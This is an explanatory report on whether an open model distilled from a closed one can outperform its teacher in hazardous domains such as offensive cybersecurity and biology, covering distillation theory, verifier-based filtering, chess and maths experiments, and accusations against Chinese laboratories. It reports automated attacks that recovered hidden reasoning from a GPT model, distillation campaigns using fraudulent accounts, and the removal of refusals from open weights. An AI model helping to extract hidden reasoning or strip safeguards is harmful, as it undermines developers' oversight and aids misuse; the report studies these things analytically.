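# Whether a distilled open model can exceed its closed teacher in a hazardous domain

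## What distillation is and what counts as exceeding the teacher

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often distil their own models, using the outputs of a large, expensive one to train a smaller, cheaper version for customers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this practice as widely used and legitimate. The contested case is when developers distil someone else's closed model and then publish the student for everyone.

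Developers of open models publish the weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts to shape the model's behavior. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, uses "open weights" for models that anyone can download and run, and reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are neither. Their customers send text to the developer's servers through an interface (an API) and get text back. By contrast, anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, including to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the weights.

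Common descriptions of distillation imply that a distilled model can't become more capable than its teacher in a domain like offensive cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. Anthropic's post defines distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, states that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Neither source gives a measurement to support this, and Anthropic's definition only specifies which model is more capable when training begins.

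### The forms of distillation

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. The classical form of distillation, which Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, trace to work by Hinton and colleagues in 2015, trains the student to match those probabilities. Write $c$ for the text so far, $a$ for a candidate next token, $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $\pi$ for the student's. The quantity to minimise at that point in the text is

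$$-\sum_{a} q(a \mid c)\,\log \pi(a \mid c)$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A teacher that puts 60% on one word and 35% on another conveys both preferences this way, whereas the word it actually writes conveys only one.

Without the teacher's probabilities, distillation reduces to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict example texts token by token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) derives this by setting $q$ to 1 for the token the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. Training on a closed model's answers is therefore the same procedure as training on a textbook, except that a model wrote the text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) remarks that people call this distillation "inaccurately". That seems fair given the history, but usage has changed, and from here on "distillation" without qualification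 means training on written answers.

A known weakness of training on the teacher's answers is that the student studies text it did not write. In Song and Zheng's example, once the student makes a wrong step in a maths solution, the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. Errors can also compound. If the student errs at a small rate $\epsilon$ in situations the teacher would have reached, its total error over $T$ steps can, in the worst case, grow like $\epsilon T^2$, because each mistake takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

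On-policy distillation trains the student on answers it writes itself. The teacher only computes the probability of each token in those answers. The training signal at each token is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, so training makes a token more likely when the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely when the teacher gives it a lower one. This signal can mislead, because even a strong teacher can be a poor guide to continuing from another model's mistake. Song and Zheng cite evidence from mathematical reasoning that a fixed teacher continues less accurately the more student-written text it has to continue from.

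On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, so researchers have been looking for substitutes that use only its text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies the case where the student writes new answers and gets feedback based on the teacher's written responses. In *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on models that operate websites, the teacher rewrites the student's responses so that the corrections stay close to what the student would have written. Other methods train a separate model to tell teacher answers from student answers, and reward the student when its answers are classified as the teacher's. All of these methods respond to the student's own behaviour, but a rewrite only provides text to imitate, and a reward gives one judgement for a whole answer, whereas on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities gives one for every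 token.

### What a closed teacher gives away

*SODA* (2026), another paper on distilling from closed models, calls text-only access the practical reality with models such as GPT-5 or Claude. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see a model's final responses, summaries of its reasoning, and its interactions with tools. They don't see the reasoning itself, the long chain of thought that current models produce before they answer. OpenAI regards it as especially valuable to a distiller because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

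Anthropic sets similar limits. According to its developer documentation page *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Customers get at most a summary written by a separate model, and on recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 they get one only if they ask for it. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer may lead to a refusal. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes the same arrangement, with summaries on request. When reasoning has to carry over between turns of a conversation, OpenAI keeps it in a form the customer can't read. With open teachers, the full reasoning can be available. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to return it from gpt-oss, its open-weight family, though its hosted models don't offer this feature.

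Hidden reasoning has sometimes been recoverable. OpenAI ran automated attacks that tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. These are OpenAI's own results and cover only the attacks it thought of. Still, the 54.0% success rate suggests that a determined distiller of the earlier model could have obtained much more than summaries of its reasoning.

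Token probabilities (APIs call them logprobs) are also hard to get. Anthropic's compatibility layer, which lets customers call Claude with OpenAI's software, ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the field empty (*OpenAI SDK compatibility*). In July 2025 Microsoft listed them as unsupported for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, its cloud service. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message to the same effect, although one of them did get some logprobs from GPT-5.1. Logprobs for the teacher's own answer would still not be enough for on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote.

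This limits which laboratory results carry over. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026), for example, studies on-policy distillation from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, into three smaller models of the same family, with the teacher scoring every token. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI could repeat it with a current Claude or GPT model as the teacher. A student that does well under these conditions might not do as well with only text to learn from. If a student falls short even with token scores, that is only weak evidence that text-only students would too, because the study used small students (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) and 13,597 maths problems, and a well-funded distiller can use a bigger student and collect far more data.

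### Verifiers, repeated attempts and votes

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, some process assigns a reward, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. The cleanest source of reward is a verifier, an automatic check of whether the attempt succeeded, such as a test suite for a program or an answer key for a maths problem. The result of this check does not depend on the teacher, so a solution the teacher would never have found earns the same reward as one it would have written. This is the main reason to suspect that a student can exceed its teacher. Because RL needs nothing from the teacher, RL results from open models also carry over to students of closed models more easily than distillation results do.

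The standard measures of success count attempts. pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single task on which each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every attempt fails. With $p = 0.1$, ten attempts give about 65%.

The formula applies to each task separately. Using a benchmark's average score for $p$ overstates the result, because a benchmark usually contains some tasks on which $p$ is close to zero. One student in *Solving Without Stopping* had an average single-attempt score of 0.427 before distillation. Applied to that average, the formula predicts that the student would solve nearly every problem given 32 or 48 attempts at each, but it solved 0.736 of them.

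pass@k also credits a success without asking how anyone would find it among the failures. With a verifier that's easy: run the check on each attempt and keep one that passes. Without one, a common substitute is self-consistency, which means sampling several answers and taking the most frequent. It works when answers are short enough to compare, like a number or a multiple-choice letter, and when the model's most common answer is in fact the right one.

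### What "exceed" can mean

"The student exceeds the teacher" can be a claim about one benchmark or a much broader claim about a whole domain. Epoch AI tabulates scores for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and for students distilled from it. The student with 7 billion parameters trails the teacher by less than 5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems (92.8% against 97.3%), but by 22 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions (49.1% against 71.5%). Epoch AI also warns that distilled models may be more likely to suit a specific set of benchmarks and do less well in general. A student's lead on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it exceeds the teacher across the domain.

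A student can also appear to beat its teacher because it gets more attempts. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the largest student, after distillation in the mode without long reasoning, solved 79.1% of the problems in at least one of its 32 or 48 attempts. Its teacher solved 59.5% in a single attempt, but 86.9% when given as many attempts as the student. Unequal access to tools can have the same effect. If the student has a code interpreter and a search engine while the teacher answers from memory, the comparison mostly measures the tools, which the teacher could have used too.

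In hazardous domains, refusals also complicate the comparison, because a refused task scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. The served teacher is the closed model as customers get it, with refusals, filters and usage limits. The unrestricted teacher is the same model with refusals and filters removed, as its developer or a government evaluator can test it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a closed model could solve 60 of 100 tasks but refuses 80 of them, and solves 12 of the 20 it accepts. A student that refuses nothing and solves 25 has more than twice the served teacher's score because it is more compliant. It is still much less capable than the closed model, with less than half of the unrestricted teacher's score.

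From here on, "exceed" therefore means that the student scores higher than the unrestricted teacher on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget. Budget means the number of attempts and how much the model may write in each. Equal spending is a different condition, which favours a small, cheap student. Outside researchers can rarely run this test because they rarely have access to the unrestricted teacher. When they compare a student with a closed model in a hazardous domain, it is safest to assume they tested the served version.

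In this test, the student learns from the served teacher but has to beat the unrestricted one. Refusals keep some of the most relevant material out of the student's training data, but not everything useful. OpenAI points out that its models help with coding and defensive security, and that a student trained on many such harmless outputs may pick up skills that also apply to attacks.

For misuse, the looser comparison still matters, arguably more than the strict one. Somebody planning an attack can't use the unrestricted teacher. Their realistic options are open-weight models and the served teacher, including anything they can get it to do despite its safeguards. In the invented example, the student raises the number of tasks they can complete from 12 to 25, and that gain is the same even though the unrestricted teacher would have solved 60. Both companies make this argument. OpenAI worries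 that a student could help with cyberattacks that the original model would have refused to assist or its safeguards would have blocked, and Anthropic considers illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep their teachers' safeguards. Both have a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, and Anthropic's post includes no measurement of how distilled models behave. But the argument doesn't depend on who makes it, and users can train away any refusals that remain in an open-weight model.

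### Hazardous domains and the problem of checking

In this report, a domain is hazardous when competence in it could help someone do serious harm and the harmful uses require much the same skills as the good ones. OpenAI's examples are a model that finds software vulnerabilities for defenders but could also help an attacker exploit them, and a model that assists biological research but could also help someone develop a dangerous pathogen. Because the skills overlap, a developer can't leave the capability out without giving up the legitimate use, so it relies on refusals and filters, which a student model doesn't necessarily inherit.

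Hazardous domains differ in whether a machine can distinguish success from failure. In cybersecurity it often can. A program in a test environment can check whether an attempt gained unauthorized access, and can do so thousands of times a day. In biology and chemistry, the real test requires a laboratory, materials and skilled people, and can take days or weeks. A machine can grade multiple-choice biology questions, but these test knowledge, and a model might improve on them without becoming much better at helping with laboratory work. Even in cybersecurity, an automatic check can't easily determine whether real defenders would have noticed an intrusion.

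RL with a verifier needs such a check, and so does picking the one good attempt out of fifty. When no check is available, developers can have a model grade the answers. Song and Zheng describe methods that derive grading criteria from the differences between teacher and student answers, and Anthropic reports that one distillation campaign it detected used Claude as a grader for RL. But then the reward depends on the teacher again, and the student loses some of the independence that made RL look like a way to exceed the teacher. How much it loses is unclear, because a model can sometimes recognise a better answer than it would have written.

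## The main positions and who holds them

Most of the public debate about distillation concerns Chinese developers, because US companies accuse them of distilling Claude and GPT models and many of these developers publish their weights. People in this debate usually have general capability or commercial competition in mind, and few discuss hazardous domains specifically. Some compare the student with one particular teacher, while others compare a company with the whole frontier, so they can seem to disagree more than they do.

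### The student stays below the teacher

In NSTM-4, a memorandum sent to federal agencies on 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. He wrote that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost" (quoted in Defense One, *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models*).

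Kratsios wrote only that models distilled through covert campaigns against closed models do not match the original. He did not claim that they can't, or that weaker copies are harmless. According to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*, the memo warns that distillation lets foreign actors strip security protocols from the models they build.

The best argument for this view is that a student learns from the teacher's replies to the distiller's questions, which are a small sample of what the teacher could have written. Those questions are likely to resemble popular benchmarks, so the student can come close to the teacher on the benchmarks and still be well behind on everything the questions didn't cover. In hazardous domains, the sample is even smaller because the teacher refuses to answer some questions.

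Researchers made this argument well before the White House did. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned three open models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion), on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data from ChatGPT. Most of the data came from conversations that users had posted publicly, including about 50,000 dialogues from ShareGPT.

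About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated around 70% of the students' answers as equal or better. But on benchmarks of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the students did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the students had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. In one example, the student's answer to a technical question is completely wrong but has the same layout and confident tone as ChatGPT's.

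In the same paper, however, imitating one skill worked far better than imitating everything at once. When the researchers trained the student on 6,000 synthetic examples written to resemble a single benchmark of factual questions about Wikipedia topics, its accuracy rose sharply and quickly approached ChatGPT's. This matters because someone who wants a model for offensive cybersecurity needs only that domain, not the teacher's whole range.

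Their conclusion was also explicitly about the methods of 2023. They thought that an unwieldy amount of imitation data, or a more capable base model, could close the gap. Distillers now have much more data and more capable base models. By one estimate, described below, two Chinese companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, at least a thousand times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. The paper is still a good warning against judging a student by how its answers read, but it is weak evidence about the limit for a large modern student.

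### Distillation helps a follower catch up, and overtaking takes more

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, thinks a company with a tenth of the frontier's computing power has a chance of overtaking the leaders only if it finds better algorithms and data on its own. It thinks copying the leaders' innovations and distillation, which means training on the outputs of their models, mainly help the company catch up. It guesses, with little confidence, that distillation makes up for only part of a tenfold compute gap.

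The reasoning is that a follower can only copy what already exists, and the leader will have moved on by the time the follower has collected the data and trained on it. The leader could also keep its best models for itself or for selected customers, leaving nothing new to distil. Epoch AI does allow for an indirect route to overtaking, because a company that has caught up cheaply needs a smaller breakthrough of its own to get ahead.

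This claim concerns the frontier, and it doesn't rule out a student surpassing its own teacher. A company could train on a model from last winter, surpass it by summer, and still trail newer models from the teacher's developer.

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, gives a more technical version in his Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February 2026 accusations. His main argument is that the best current models need RL at large scale. Most of the compute for RL goes into generating the model's own attempts, which text from another model can't replace. A distiller can therefore save money on examples and task preparation, but still has to pay for the most demanding stage of training.

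Lambert also estimates how much data the accused companies obtained. Anthropic attributed about 16.4 million exchanges to MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he gets 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve a model's later training. For comparison, Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of comparable fine-tuning data, and he considers ten times that reasonable. But he warns that volume is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that data from a particular teacher unexpectedly makes a student worse, and working out how to use it is itself a research problem.

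Lambert expects a negligible effect for DeepSeek, to which Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges. He may be slightly too dismissive. On his own assumptions, those exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, and Epoch AI notes that around 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models. But those models were much smaller than a flagship model, and DeepSeek has plenty of good data of its own, so he is probably right that this campaign made little difference.

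Lambert argues that well-funded companies still use distillation because it is a way to buy computing power. Chinese developers can't get enough chips to generate all the training data they want, and getting access to a banned API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to what these companies' models can do, and he doubts anyone could easily express its benefit in months gained.

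Later reporting suggests that distillation matters a good deal for the speed of development. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, unnamed sources told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had slowed Moonshot and Z.AI (also called Zhipu), which develops the GLM models. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects obstacles to distillation to delay updates to existing models in the near term, because those updates depend on later-stage training. He expects limits on computing power to delay new flagships, which need large pretraining runs.

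People who hold the catch-up view also disagree about how much distillation contributes. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The Straits Times reports that two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of them claimed that distillation alone would take a company past the frontier.

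### The student can pass the teacher

The most direct reply to NSTM-4 came a day later, in Lebovic's *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026). Lebovic quotes Kratsios's sentence about full performance and argues that it was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently. His main example is Z.AI's GLM 5.1, which outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on his private cybersecurity test. Others allege that Z.AI distilled GLM 5.1 from Opus 4.6.

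Kratsios had already allowed that distilled models can look comparable on selected benchmarks, so Lebovic has to show more than that. He points out that the vulnerabilities in his test aren't public, so a developer can't have trained on them, and that a model either finds and exploits a vulnerability or fails to. These points answer the suspicion of benchmark tuning well, but they don't establish that GLM 5.1 learned from Opus 4.6. Lebovic claims only that students can exceed their teachers in many domains of interest, including cybersecurity, and he grants that newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still beat GLM 5.1.

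Lambert partly holds this position too. In the same Interconnects essay, he recalls that Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. He writes that students can surpass their teachers with fast iteration and high-quality data. He thinks Chinese models are unlikely to pass the American frontier this way, but objects to the idea that they never could. He gives no source for how Anthropic trained Sonnet. A company distilling its own model can also use the full reasoning and token probabilities, which outsiders mostly can't get, so the example is weaker evidence about closed teachers than it seems.

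The general argument that a student can surpass its teacher is that the student draws on more than the teacher's answers. It also has knowledge from its own pretraining. The distiller can also filter the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves 60% of a set of problems on a typical attempt. If the distiller samples several solutions to each problem and uses a verifier to keep only the correct ones, the student's training data is better than the teacher's average work. Reinforcement learning can then reward solutions that the teacher never wrote.

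A student can also have several teachers. One source in The Business Times says Moonshot began distilling from Google's and Meta's models as data from Anthropic and OpenAI became harder to obtain. If one teacher is better at mathematics and another at operating software, a student of both could beat each of them overall without adding anything that neither had. Strictly, that would count as exceeding a teacher, but it's less impressive than finding something new.

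### Which models are students, and of whom

All three camps draw on real models whose training nobody outside the companies can inspect. The most detailed public accusation is Anthropic's disclosure of 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
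|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewording politically sensitive material |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and coordinating tools |

Coding and tool use are relevant to cybersecurity, though none of these targets is openly hazardous. Anthropic says it made the attributions with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. It also reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

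If the attributions are right, they show that these companies collected the data. Anthropic goes further and says that the laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Evidence about accounts and traffic can't show that, because it doesn't reveal what went into training or how much worse the model would have been without the extracted data. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, whose author favours sanctions against the laboratories, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any of them, and that the debate has rested on disclosures by the companies the laboratories targeted. A bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026 would require the US government to investigate such campaigns, and the author hopes this would show what role distillation plays at each laboratory.

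Lambert worries that the term "distillation attacks" makes this harder to think about. According to the notes on his essay in bayesiansapien's *The Distillation Panic* (2026), he objects that it lumps a standard training method together with jailbreaks, false identities and breaches of terms of service. A company can be guilty of all three and still have gained little from the data.

Anthropic's accusations had grown by September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, and the company linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation. It attributed more than 151 million of these, made between May and July, to Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, according to the news page of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. It attributed over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic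 Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had passed its customers' requests to Claude without telling them and trained on the replies. Moonshot declined to comment, and China's Commerce Ministry had already said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation have "no factual or legal basis", according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*.

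The most heated dispute is over Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot launched in mid-July 2026. Within a week Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. He said the company had built an internal platform that distilled American models and switched between access routes to avoid detection. The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes two pieces of public evidence. Users circulated a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

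That makes it likely that K3's training data included text from Claude, but it doesn't show how the text got there or how much it helped. People often post chatbot conversations online, and Gudibande and colleagues built most of their ChatGPT dataset from such posts without using OpenAI's API. A developer could collect some of Claude's self-descriptions the same way, although Anthropic's figures for Moonshot, if accurate, make deliberate collection the more plausible explanation.

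Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that several AI experts rejected the White House's claims as unsupported. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, joked that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July. The timing is a fair argument against the idea that Fable 5 explains most of K3. It is a weaker one against distillation in general, because Moonshot could have used earlier Claude models for months and could have added fine-tuning data late without retraining from scratch. Moonshot itself credits changes to the model's architecture.

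Others were more cautious. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). OpenAI later announced that it had stopped an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning and had traced some of the activity to people connected with Moonshot, according to VOA. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

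This uncertainty weakens real-world comparisons. An open model that outscores Claude may be a student that surpassed its teacher, or its developer may have hardly used Claude and simply built a better model. A lower score isn't good evidence that a distilled model can't exceed its teacher, because the developer may have distilled very little or lacked the computing power to use what it collected.

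Whether K3 exceeded its teacher depends on which model taught it and which test is used. The Insider reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks but trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 therefore fell short if its teacher was Fable 5, as Kratsios claims. But the customer requests that Anthropic says Moonshot diverted went mostly to Opus models, and if Opus 4.8 was the main teacher, K3 came out ahead. K3 also placed above Fable 5 on Arena's coding leaderboard.

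Someone worried about misuse doesn't need to know which models K3 learned from to judge what it can do today. That information helps predict what the next distilled model could do, but controlled experiments are better evidence because the researchers choose the teacher and know exactly what the student learned from.

### The disputed points

- NSTM-4 suggests that training on a teacher's answers leaves the student below the teacher, while Lambert thinks that sufficiently good data can put it ahead.
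- RL may give a student abilities that its teacher lacks, or it may mostly make the student more reliable at things it could already do.
- Repeated sampling, voting and tools may favour a student that its owner can run without limits, or they may help the teacher at least as much.
- Lebovic believes that students' gains extend to real cybersecurity work, but gains in fields with quick automatic checks may not carry over to biology and chemistry.
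- A student that passes its teacher may have reached the frontier, or it may only have beaten a model that the teacher's developer has already surpassed.

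## Whether training on the teacher's answers alone sets a ceiling

We can expect a ceiling on mathematical grounds because a student that learns only by imitation has finished training once it behaves exactly like its teacher, mistakes included. The argument is valid, but its assumptions don't always hold in practice. Experiments give some idea of how much the student benefits when they don't.

### Why imitation should stop at the teacher

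The loss introduced earlier, which compares the teacher's probabilities $q$ with the student's probabilities $\pi$, splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_{a} q(a)\,\log \pi(a) \;=\; -\sum_{a} q(a)\,\log q(a) \;+\; \sum_{a} q(a)\,\log \frac{q(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

The first part depends only on the teacher, so training can't change it. The second part, called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A distiller who has only written answers sees only samples from $q$, but over enough answers the average loss approaches the same value.

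The loss formula doesn't account for whether an answer is correct. If the teacher gives a certain wrong answer 30% of the time, the student with the lowest possible loss also gives it 30% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of this that also covers several teachers. Suppose $k$ experts write the training data, and a randomly chosen expert answers each question. With unlimited data and no limit on what the student can represent, the student learns the average of the experts' distributions. If it then answers by sampling from that average, its expected score $R$ is

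$$R(\text{student}) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\text{expert}_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(\text{expert}_i)$$

because an average can't exceed its largest member. With a single teacher, the student's score equals the teacher's. Real students have limited data and limited size, so they should end up somewhat lower.

This proof assumes that the student answers by sampling from what it learned, that the distiller doesn't filter the teacher's answers, and that the student starts with no knowledge of its own. If any of these assumptions is false, the student might be able to exceed its teacher.

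### Averaging out the teacher's errors

A teacher might answer a question correctly 40% of the time and give each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A student that learns these probabilities and samples from them is also right 40% of the time. If the student always gives its most likely answer instead, it is right every time.

However, the teacher can also always choose its likeliest answer, and would then be right every time too. This method lowers accuracy when the most frequent answer is wrong. If the teacher is right 40% of the time but gives one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the method takes both models from 40% to zero on that question.

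A language model's temperature setting controls how strongly it favours its most likely outputs, and near zero the model almost always picks the most likely one. Zhang and colleagues show that a student beats its best expert at sufficiently low temperatures if and only if the student's most likely answers beat that expert. They also show that this always happens when the student learns from a single expert who knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random.

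They tested the idea on chess. From about a billion human games played on the website Lichess, they kept only those between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a 50-million-parameter model on each set. The models learned to predict the next character in a game's written record, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then estimated each model's rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

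At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by chess players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' errors are less varied, and the openings and endgames they could measure did show less variety at higher rating cutoffs. They say a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same comparison doesn't hold between 1500 and 2000.

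Most of the improvement came from a few positions. For the weakest model, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions, which is consistent with the model avoiding occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find new solutions beyond those of its experts.

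The chess result transfers only partly to distillation. Human players can't lower their own sampling temperature, so the chess model did surpass the people it learned from. A closed model, however, can answer at low temperature or take a majority vote over several attempts, so averaging out the errors of a single closed teacher doesn't make the student better than that teacher under equal conditions.

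A student trained on the answers of several teachers can outscore all of them. Suppose two teachers each answer a different half of a subject's questions perfectly and pick at random among ten answers, one of them correct, on the other half. Each scores 55% overall. A student trained equally on both gives the right answer a probability of 55% on every question and each wrong answer 5%. If it samples, it scores 55%, as the ceiling argument predicts, but if it always gives the likeliest answer, it scores 100%. Neither teacher could reach 100% by giving its own likeliest answer, because it rates all ten answers as equally likely on half the questions.

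Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of this example. The result depends on the ignorant teacher guessing evenly, but real models often repeat the same wrong answer. If the ignorant teacher did that here, the right and wrong answers would tie at 50%. A distiller who knows each teacher's strengths can avoid the problem by sending each question to the stronger teacher. The ceiling proof doesn't cover this approach because it assumes that experts answer at random, and Zhang and colleagues leave the approach to future work.

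Error averaging is also harder with long answers. A chess move is a single choice, but a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it gives an answer, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not lead to the most likely final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, reports that always choosing the most likely token made such models repeat themselves more, so DeepSeek tested them at a temperature of 0.6.

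### Keeping only the correct answers

A distiller who can check answers doesn't have to train on the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher is right 40% of the time on a question, the chance that eight independent samples include at least one correct answer is

$$1 - 0.6^8 \approx 98.3\%$$

A student trained only on the answers that pass the check learns to imitate the teacher's correct answers rather than its whole distribution. A student that did this perfectly would always get that question right, compared with 40% of the time for the teacher.

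As with pass@k, the gain from filtering depends on how often the teacher solves each question. If a teacher always solves the same four questions in ten and never the other six, filtering its answers gains nothing. Real teachers solve some questions only some of the time. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, on an average attempt, and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. Filtering those attempts could therefore supply correct solutions to about 90% of the problems rather than 80%, but to none of the remaining tenth.

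The student also has to apply what it learned to new questions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, ran a useful test of this with two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math and Qwen2.5-3B. They sampled 256 answers from each model to every question in a set of 7,500 maths problems, kept up to eight correct ones per question, and trained the same model on them. Because the student and the teacher start out identical, any improvement comes from the filtering. They did the same with versions of the two models that had already gone through RL. These are the scores on 500 test problems:

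| Model | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.6% | 54.9% |
| Original model, trained on its own checked answers | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| RL model | 74.8% | 63.6% |
| RL model, trained on its own checked answers | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Original model, trained on the RL model's checked answers | 74.2% | 64.5% |

Filtering helped a lot on the training questions, where the 1.5B model rose from 64.0% to 74.7%, but very little on new ones. For the RL models, the change on new questions was close to zero. Current closed teachers have also gone through RL, which already makes answers that pass a check more likely, so filtering may add less.

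In the last row, a student trained on the checked answers of a better teacher of the same size almost exactly matched it. The 3B student scored 0.9 points higher, but that is only four or five problems out of 500, too few to count as surpassing the teacher. The students caught up with their teachers but did not clearly surpass them. The experiments used small models, one subject and a single round of training, and a distiller with millions of varied, checkable tasks might do better.

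Filtering, like RL, is easier in cybersecurity than in biology or chemistry because answers are easier to verify. Without a verifier, a distiller could keep the teacher's most common answer to each question. For DeepSeek-R1, voting over 64 attempts raises the AIME score from 79.8% to 86.7%. A student that learned to give the winning answer on its first attempt would outscore a single attempt by the teacher, but not the teacher's vote. This filter has the same weakness as error averaging, because it keeps a wrong answer whenever that answer is the most common one.

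### A student that knows more than its teacher shows

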